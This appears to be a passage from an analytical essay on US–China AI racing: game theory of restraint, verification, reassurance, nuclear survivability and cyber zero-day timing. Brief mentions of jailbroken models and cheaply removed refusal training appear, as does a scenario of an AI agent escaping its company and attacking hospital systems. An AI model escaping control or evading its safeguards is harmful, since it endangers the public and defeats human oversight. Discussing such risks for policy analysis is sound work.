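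Racing can also shorten the lead it is supposed to protect. Suppose the United States and China are advancing equally fast, and China would need 12 months to reach the present American position. If both then double their speed, the distance between them stays the same, but China can cover it in six months. The United States can win back the lost time only if it speeds up more than China does. A six-month safety check that relied on human reviewers would still take six months, and legislation would take as long as it does now.

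Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads already disappear too fast to justify sacrificing safety, citing a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Aschenbrenner could reply that only the gap at the start of an intelligence explosion matters. But if AI spreads this quickly, the country in second place also has less to fear from being behind.

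A country can also lose its lead if a rival steals its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach the top in a few months. Aschenbrenner agrees with his critics that security is too weak. He thinks China could easily steal the key algorithms or a finished model, and then overtake the United States by being less careful with it. His main practical demand is for much tighter security at the companies. This is probably the best part of his case, because better security lengthens a lead without anyone having to skip a test.

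Finally, the leader has to be willing to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who can't stop. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that some safety research needs advanced models, which gives developers a reason to build them but also to pause once they have them. Aschenbrenner wants that pause, but the public text of Hegseth's memo sets no point at which the department would take one. A government that has measured its success by speed for years may find it hard to recognise when it is far enough ahead to slow down.

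Abiri questions whether safety rules slow a country down much. He argues that clear rules can attract investment and speed up development, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That may be true of rules about disclosure or liability, but not of the hardest case, a pause, because a six-month pause delays development by six months however well it is designed. His argument about security is stronger. If capabilities spread within months, a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead will soon face rivals and terrorists who have the same dangerous models.

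### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing reply that if one country holds back, its rival will take the lead. In the opening game, they assume that moving first while the rival holds back is worth more than the 4 from mutual restraint, and that being left behind is worth 0. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would add that the 4 isn't available, because any agreement would collapse. He also thinks a close race would be nearly as bad as losing, so he wants a clear lead.

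Kreps changes a different number, the payoff when both countries race. If they raced quickly and openly, she would expect the result to be much better than the 1 in the opening game. Suppose it were worth 3, the same as the payoff for going first. A race would then be more likely, because a state would need to be 75% confident of its rival's restraint before it held back, up from 50% in the original game.

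Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' payoffs and revise them twice:

| Our payoff | Racers' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and that racing is no longer the dominant choice in the last column. Racing is no longer strictly dominant there, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, racing and waiting are equally good, and if the rival races, racing is better. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. For this to be a stag hunt, racing alone has to be worth less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would hold back when it was more than two-thirds confident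 that its rival would too.

Their better answer is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent who is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. If the United States races, China may conclude that it has to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that Aschenbrenner's account of a dangerous world helps create that world.

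Suppose there is a 90% chance that China races if the United States does. With the numbers in the last column, racing is then worth 1.2 to the United States, and restraint is worth more if it brings the chance of a Chinese race below 60%. Even with the racers' own payoffs, restraint would be better if it brought that chance below about 27%. This assumes that China could see American restraint and would have time to respond.

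The objection about handing China the lead is therefore strongest if China would race whatever the United States did, as Aschenbrenner expects. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China has not started racing, the United States may still have a good deal of influence over whether it does, and would lose much of that influence by racing first.

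## The case for mutual restraint

Supporters of restraint think a rival would also prefer to hold back if it could check that nobody was cheating, whereas supporters of racing assume it will take any lead it can get. Katzke and Futerman side with restraint and call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They think a superintelligence project could lead to a war, the loss of human control over the AI, or a coup by the few people who control it. A state that takes these dangers seriously would prefer to avoid a race, even if it expected to win.

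### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. But they describe a game in which a state should race if its rival does, so the 2 and the 0 are presumably swapped. If they are switched back, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

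That is far less trust than the opening game required, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be quite poor and still work. But the threshold is low because racing alone is valued at only 2. A government that thought superintelligence would be fairly safe in its own hands might value racing alone at 9.5, and it would then need to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The case for restraint therefore depends on governments believing in the dangers, and they say political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

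They also describe a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% risk to 5% would reverse that decision, even though China might still cheat.

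Inspections can build confidence quickly. Suppose a state is 70% sure that its rival is keeping an agreement, and an inspection would catch cheating 60% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the state should become about 85% sure, and after a second clean inspection about 94% sure. This assumes that the second inspection would also have a 60% chance of catching cheating that the first one missed. If the rival is cheating at a site the inspectors don't know about, repeating the inspections won't reveal it.

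### What an inspection gives away

Arms races are expensive, yet rivals sign few treaties to stop them. Katzke and Futerman take their explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack it. If no inspection can show compliance without also helping the rival attack, both states may prefer the arms race.

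Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that two features of a technology determine how bad this trade-off is. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is how widely the army and the economy use it, because close inspection of a widely used technology exposes more secrets.

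AI in general does badly on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think a ban on superintelligence projects is more promising. Such a project would need the largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. States could also train their biggest models away from the computers that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without seeing the military systems.

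The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because developers hope to reach superintelligence by improving the same general models they already sell. As Abecassis observed about MAIM, a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train models with much less computing power.

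Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads and revealed little else. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show what an AI system will do.

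An agreement on AI would have to cover at least four things:

| What to check | What outsiders can see today | What a closer check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many the main factories make, but not where every chip ends up | Which companies and agencies have the most computing power |
| Data centres | The size of the buildings and signs of their power use | Layout and weak points, which would help a saboteur |
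| Training runs | Very little | Training methods, and perhaps the model itself |
| Military uses | What armies choose to show, or use in battle | War plans, and how fast forces can respond |

Katzke and Futerman would rely mainly on the methods in the second row of the table, because satellites can already spot huge data centres without giving either side new information. They would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips.

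Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less optimistic. A rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. To rule out secret systems, it might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the other country. Checking the known systems is hard too. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a model that passes a test might be dangerous a month later.

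The last row, a promise that a human will decide whether to launch a missile, is probably the hardest to verify because it concerns procedures and software in the most secret part of an army. An inspector could confirm that an officer sits at the controls and still not know whether the officer has time to disagree with the machine.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the hardest case for the view that rivals will keep a ban because it suits them both. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then backed a treaty that banned members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

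Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government was expanding its programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. Western governments began to grasp its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

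The Soviet Union may have cheated because it thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991 and saw there wasn't one. If the leadership shared his belief, the two countries were in a stag hunt, and inspections in the 1970s might have saved the treaty.

Soviet leaders may also have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. They could cheat with little risk because vaccine factories gave them excellent cover. In that case they were playing a prisoner's dilemma, and only inspections that could catch them, backed by a penalty, would have deterred them. Alibek's account can't settle this, because he didn't order the expansion. But it suggests that a state can keep suspecting a rival for two decades after the rival has stopped.

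Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments that each know the other is rational might need little verification and hardly any enforcement. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence against this. Katzke and Futerman could answer that superintelligence would threaten its owner far more than anthrax does, which makes cheating less attractive. Yet the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk didn't persuade the Soviet government to stop, so a state may tolerate considerable danger to its own people.

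Inspections might not have been enough either. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts denied any weapons work. A decade later the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention. It argued that inspections would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

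The largest AI data centres are much harder to hide than a fermenter in a vaccine factory, so an AI agreement would be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons. But being deceived could do far more harm. When the Soviet Union secretly broke that ban, the United States, which had kept its promise, survived because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If a secret AI project gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the state that had kept its promise might have no way to deter an attack.

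### What a leading state could do alone

A state can reassure its rivals without waiting for a treaty. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince China or Russia that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them as independent countries. The aim is to make a preventive attack less tempting.

Making sacrifices to reassure rivals doesn't work well here, because an aggressive government has even more reason to make them than a peaceful one. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one, and a preventive war would do 50 worth of harm to either. The peaceful government would sacrifice up to 50 to reassure its rivals and avoid war. The aggressive one would sacrifice up to 150, since it would also gain a chance at dominance. In this model, a promise restrains the aggressive government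 only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 100. Angry voters and allies seem unlikely to impose a penalty that large on a country that has just become dominant.

As Jervis pointed out, sincere leaders can't bind their successors. They may also feel differently themselves once dominance is easy.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone:

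- The United States could keep up regular diplomacy, so that rivals can watch for changes in its aims.
- It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- It could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint and make it harder for officials to remove the limits on military AI.
- It could show Congress more of its secret AI weapons programmes and consult it before any first strike.

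The last of these would need careful drafting. An earlier bill on war powers covered combat only if it involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack carried out by AI could fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

Model specifications have a more basic problem, because users can often get AI systems to break their developers' rules. China also couldn't easily confirm that the American military was using a version with the rule about sovereignty, and the next model might leave it out. New rules for AI weapons might alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready. Hegseth's drive to remove "blockers" also conflicts with most of this list.

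Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative ideas. The first is escrow, in which the United States would give a third party something valuable that the United States would lose if it attacked. For instance, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a country with superintelligence might be rich enough not to care about losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

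Politics may rule this out first. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* that Trump said in November 2026 he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers.

The second idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up most of the American arsenal, and each side would have a motive to fool the weapons' sensors. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace would be harder to fool. The third idea is automatic punishment, in which sensors that detected an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a diplomatic version, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted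 to stop them. A false alarm in the AI version could disable a country's defences when it had done nothing wrong.

Mutual restraint looks hopeless if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure. The rough calculation from the discussion of preventive attack shows how much this matters. Suppose China sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined chance is about 22%. If a Chinese attack would work 70% of the time, it would prevent an expected loss of about 0.08, which is more than the expected loss of 0.05 from nuclear retaliation. If American restraint cut the last probability to 30%, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only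 0.04, and China would do better to wait.

So the United States would only have to make its intentions seem half as likely to be bad, not prove that they are good. But if China were certain of the first two points, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of trampling was below about 14%.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy has produced promises about human control but no inspections. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither side offered a way to check that the other was complying, but the agreement set a precedent for later statements.

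In September 2026, after Xi visited the White House, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the visit. The American government promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government was vaguer, saying that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

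It isn't clear that officials held the promised exchange as a separate meeting. In a speech before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report. But he described the main business as still to come, including an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue at the summit, which took place in Shenzhen on 19 November.

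Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". But he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might allow thousands of such decisions if a human had approved the operation.

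No written statement released after the talks between the US and China included their agreement on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

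The deal is also politically fragile. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and one analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought this left Trump less able to keep his promises. Still, in its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

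Wider talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, have gone on at the UN in Geneva for about a decade, with the latest mandate running to 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The United States and Russia have both resisted one, which left the talks little chance of producing binding limits. Russia says the existing laws of war are enough. In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a UN resolution on these weapons, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

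### Are small steps worth taking?

Lonergan sees the new dialogue as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by accident. She thinks critics would be wrong to judge it as arms control, because it doesn't limit either side's AI and has no means of enforcement. Fujimoto and Benz also see a place for confidence-building measures now. Governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty about it.

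An incident channel could help if an AI agent escaped from an American company and started attacking Chinese hospital computers. In this scenario, China can't tell whether the attack is an accident or the start of a war, and it has only a few hours to decide how to respond. An American official could call to say "this wasn't us," but Patell and Guest call this cheap talk, since an attacker would say the same. The official could also explain how to block the agent. A real attacker would be reluctant to do that, so the explanation would make the denial somewhat more believable.

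In a stag hunt, a little reassurance can change a state's decision. In the version of the opening game where a state needs to be 83% sure that its rival will hold back, a dialogue that raised its confidence from 80% to 85% would be enough to make it hold back too.

The case against these measures is that they don't change the payoffs, so they can't restrain a state in a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither country has offered to slow down or to let the other inspect a data centre. The promise about human control could also do harm if it led one side to relax while the other secretly automated, and the Soviet programme shows how long such deception can last.

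This objection is much stronger against some uses of the measures than others. Two governments that fear an accidental war don't need new incentives to avoid one, so a working incident channel is useful even if they barely trust each other. A race to deploy superintelligence is different, because each government may want to win it. Exchanging advice on testing could make both countries' models somewhat safer, but neither would have to delay a release because of what the tests found.

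## Does AI give a decisive advantage to whoever moves first?

Racing makes sense only if the first country to build much better AI gains a great deal from it. Deterrence depends on that country's rivals keeping enough power to make it cautious. Whether the lead is decisive may differ between nuclear forces, computer networks and AI development. Nuclear forces matter most, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities has some protection against any other advantage the rival may gain.

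### Finding hidden missiles

Submarines and mobile launchers survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could help find them by searching satellite images, radar returns, intercepted radio signals and underwater sound much faster than human analysts can, and by combining these clues (sensor fusion). DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes an American effort to use AI to predict launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. By 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on the search, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

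Faster analysis would reduce the number of warheads needed to hit a moving launcher. In a rough example, a satellite photographs a launcher driving at 30 km/h. Analysts take an hour to notice it, and the missile fired at it takes another half-hour to arrive, by which time the launcher could be 45 km away in any direction. If one warhead disables a truck within 3 km, the attacker needs at least 225 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached. If AI cuts the hour of analysis to almost nothing, the launcher can only get 15 km away and the attacker needs about 25.

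That is a huge improvement, but 25 warheads for one launcher truck is still far too many. One warhead would be enough only if it landed less than six minutes after the last sighting. The attacker would have to watch the truck continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight, and better software can't do this without the right satellites and missiles.

Submarines are harder to find because the clues are faint sounds in a noisy ocean. In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, an essay published in Bulgarian, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even very good AI could reliably pick out a submarine's signals or spot a missile parked under a bridge. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea at the same moment.

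The attack could also be conventional. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts have long worried about "non-nuclear strategic weapons", meaning conventional weapons precise enough to destroy nuclear forces. A president might find such an attack easier to order than a nuclear one. But a conventional warhead has to land within metres of a missile truck, so the attacker would need even more recent information about the truck's location.

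### Fearon's countermeasures

James Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", gives the fullest argument that nuclear forces will survive. Fearon objects to assuming that AGI can do anything physics allows, because that rules out every defence from the start and leaves nothing to discuss. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

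He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in a private room, at least until the order goes out. It also couldn't forecast exactly how a complicated event will unfold when it can't get most of the relevant facts. Both limits help a defender, because a launcher crew can pick its next hiding place at random, and an attacker can't work out in advance whether thousands of machines and people will all perform as planned.

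Fearon also suggests specific countermeasures. He accepts that some would be costly or dangerous, and the last column adds likely drawbacks:

| What AI might do | Countermeasure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find mobile launchers | Decoys and random movements | Crews must keep moving, which causes accidents and wears out equipment |
| Track submarines in the open ocean | Move them to large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai | A lake is a much smaller area to search or bombard |
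| Break into the command network | Cut it off from other networks and use code tables printed on paper | Orders may travel more slowly, and an insider could still betray the codes |
| Stop every incoming missile | Undersea drones, or bombs hidden in advance near the target | A hidden bomb is hard to guard, and its discovery could start a war |

The lake idea came from his colleague Andrew Lim. The undersea drone has a precedent in Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly because it worried about American missile defences.

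Fearon also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be impossible for any computer, however powerful. This is probably too strong, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an attacker might settle for a good guess. The inability to test the whole attack is harder to overcome.

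AI would make that obstacle worse. The earlier table of surviving warheads assumed that each target's survival was independent of the others'. That assumption fails if an attacker relies on one AI system to find them all, because software that can recognise one camouflaged launcher can probably recognise the rest, and a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. The attack would tend to succeed or fail as a whole, and the attacker would have little idea which to expect.

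Fearon accepts that AGI could give the first mover some advantage by making a first strike more likely to succeed against a state that leaves its forces unchanged. But military bureaucracies are slow to exploit a breakthrough, so a large nuclear power such as China would probably have time to adapt. A small nuclear power with only a few launchers and no good submarines has fewer places to hide its weapons, so his argument is weaker in its case.

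He also thinks AGI could help a state win a limited conventional war. A country that gets better targeting first might seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and he gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. He expects AI to favour defenders over time, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where improved sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

### What Chinese researchers fear

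On 23 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Chinese military researchers fear the United States could use its AI to help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. The report drew on more than 100 recent studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers, and on interviews with experts and former American officials, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

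The fear resembles the launcher example above. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries about an American strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the report, also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thinks these risks are a major consideration in China's strategic planning.

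In one scenario, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing suggest that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This estimate got a lot of attention, but it concerns how fast the United States could decide, not whether it could find the missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate them and includes no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at military institutes may also have professional reasons to stress foreign threats.

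Chinese experts don't all agree. Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a 2018 Tsinghua report with a less alarming view. According to the report, better reconnaissance could reassure governments by giving them more credible information about each other, and a country worried about a first strike could build tougher silos. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) also records official Chinese plans for better early warning and "rapid response".

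Even if the fear is mistaken, it can change what China does. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that China is building more submarines that carry nuclear missiles, including a new type. American estimates put its arsenal at about 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 620 now. AI didn't start this expansion, which Xi Jinping began about ten years ago to make sure enough missiles would survive an attack. But UDN reports that Chinese experts now think AI may defeat the protection that the new silos and submarines were meant to provide. A government that believes this has a reason to build more weapons and to refuse limits on them. If it does, the United States will have more missiles to worry about and more reason to track them, which is Jervis's security dilemma.

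The more dangerous response is to fire on warning. A Pentagon report excerpted by Erickson (2025) says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China has also probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. These could let it fire back before incoming warheads land. If its leaders think AI has exposed their mobile launchers, they will rely more on this option, which carries the risk of accidental war described earlier.

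The United States can't easily correct the belief, because showing what its systems can do would teach China how to hide from them. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But according to UDN, they did not discuss AI in nuclear forces.

### When to use a secret flaw

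Cyber weapons give a state a different reason to move early. Many depend on a zero-day, a software flaw that the target doesn't know about, and stop working when somebody fixes the flaw.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when an attacker should use such a flaw. They describe it with two probabilities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the attacker can still use the flaw next year if it uses it now.
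- Persistence, P, is the chance that the attacker can still use the flaw next year if it doesn't use it now.

The stakes vary from year to year. In a quiet year the attacker might learn a minor trade secret, while in a war it might disable an air defence system. The attacker knows this year's stakes but not next year's, so its best policy is to set a threshold and use the flaw only when the stakes reach it. If q is the chance that they do, G the average stakes when they do, and w the value of a gain next year compared with one today, the flaw is worth

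V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

In the example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. Suppose stealth is 0.2, so the target will probably notice an attack and fix the flaw. If persistence is 0.8, the best threshold is 3 and the flaw is worth 4.69. If persistence is 0.4, so the target will probably find the flaw soon anyway, the best threshold is 1 and the flaw is worth 4.27.

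The difference is clearest in a year when the stakes are only 2. An attacker that uses the flaw gets 2 now plus a small chance of using it again, and one that waits gets only the chance of using it later:

| | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.69 = 2.84 | 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.27 = 2.77 |
| Keep it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 4.69 = 3.38 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 4.27 = 1.54 |

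An attacker should wait if its weapon will keep working, but strike if the weapon may soon become useless, even when the target is behaving no more threateningly. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor), any of which somebody might have fixed, but it was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev would expect the attackers to use it as soon as they could, and apparently they did.

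One objection, raised in a post on a University of Kent blog, is that attackers using the model would have to guess some of the probabilities and measure things that can't be measured, including how much damage an attack does. That is a good reason not to trust the model's exact results. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them, because a weapon that will soon expire is worth less to an attacker who waits.

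### What AI changes in cyber conflict

When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, flaws could stay secret for a long time. They cite evidence that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox. Persistence was therefore close to 1, and a patient attacker could stockpile vulnerabilities.

AI that searches code for flaws could end this waiting. If defenders used it to find and fix 60% of the flaws an attacker secretly knows about each year, persistence would fall to 0.4, and the attacker in the example would exploit them immediately. A programme to make computers safer could therefore cause a burst of attacks while it was under way.

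The attacker can use the same kind of AI to find new flaws. If the attacker can always find another, it loses nothing by using the one it has, so it should again attack whenever there is anything to gain. Hoarding flaws makes most sense when they are hard for everybody to find.

Better defence would still leave the attacker worse off. If AI also became so good at spotting intrusions that any flaw stopped working after one use, the flaw's value would fall to about 3.55 with persistence at 0.4. The attacker would once again hold back when the stakes were lowest, because it would now be certain to lose the flaw by using it.

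The balance between attackers and defenders depends on fixing software flaws as well as finding them. A browser company can send out an update within days, but a power company may have to wait months before it can shut down old equipment to fix it. An attacker who finds the flaw on the first day has all that time to use it. A count of the flaws AI has found therefore doesn't show who benefits unless we also know how long defenders took to fix them.

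Isolating important systems also helps. When Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco, the malware reached 30,000 workstations but not the most important systems, which were on separate networks. Fearon makes a similar point about nuclear command systems, and thinks any damage to them from a cyberattack would be temporary.

He also thinks widespread hacking could make war slightly less likely, because a general who suspects the enemy has hacked his computers can't be confident a complicated attack will work. That holds only if both sides are vulnerable. If one side could use AI to clear intruders out of its own systems while disabling the enemy's systems, it would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. This is probably the most plausible way AI could soon give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because it needs far less new hardware than hunting submarines.

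### How far behind the followers are

A first mover also needs a big enough lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index. By this measure, American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are close behind too. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A government that can't build a leading model can therefore download one that is only a few months behind.

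These two figures for open models don't quite match. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI also found, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months, not four. This is probably because progress comes in jumps. A big new release widens the gap in points at once, but the lag in months is counted from when the leader first reached the follower's level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, instead fits smooth lines to both sides' results, because comparing individual models can make the lag look too long or too short.

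Other measures put the two countries even closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). It also found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch's ranking. The two organisations measure performance differently, and a percentage lead is a poor guide to how many months ahead a country is. If scores on a test rise by only 5% a year, a 2.7% lead equals more than six months of progress.

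All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may have a better model that it hasn't released, and a secret government project wouldn't appear in them. So the true lead could be longer, or whoever seems to be behind could be ahead.

### What a lead of months could buy

At the present pace, a seven-month lead amounts to about 8 points. An army with GPT-5.5 would write better software than one with GPT-5 and would probably find more flaws in its enemy's networks, but it couldn't force that enemy to accept its terms. If American forces met Pete Hegseth's target of getting new models within 30 days, they could use such a lead in planning and cyber operations, though it wouldn't help much with weapons. If a new missile takes five years to build, a country that gets the idea seven months late can still field its own first by building it faster.

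A lead could become much more valuable if AI sped up research. If AI suddenly made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would do in seven months what would previously have taken nearly six years. The follower would then face the sort of gap that has decided conventional wars.

That advantage could shrink because the follower would probably also speed up once its own AI reached the same level, and because the leader would still have to build whatever it had invented. If the first new weapons took two years to produce, a rival seven months behind would have the same ideas 17 months before those weapons were ready. It could use that time to hide its forces, copy the design or attack. The lead would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into usable power within months, which is easiest with software.

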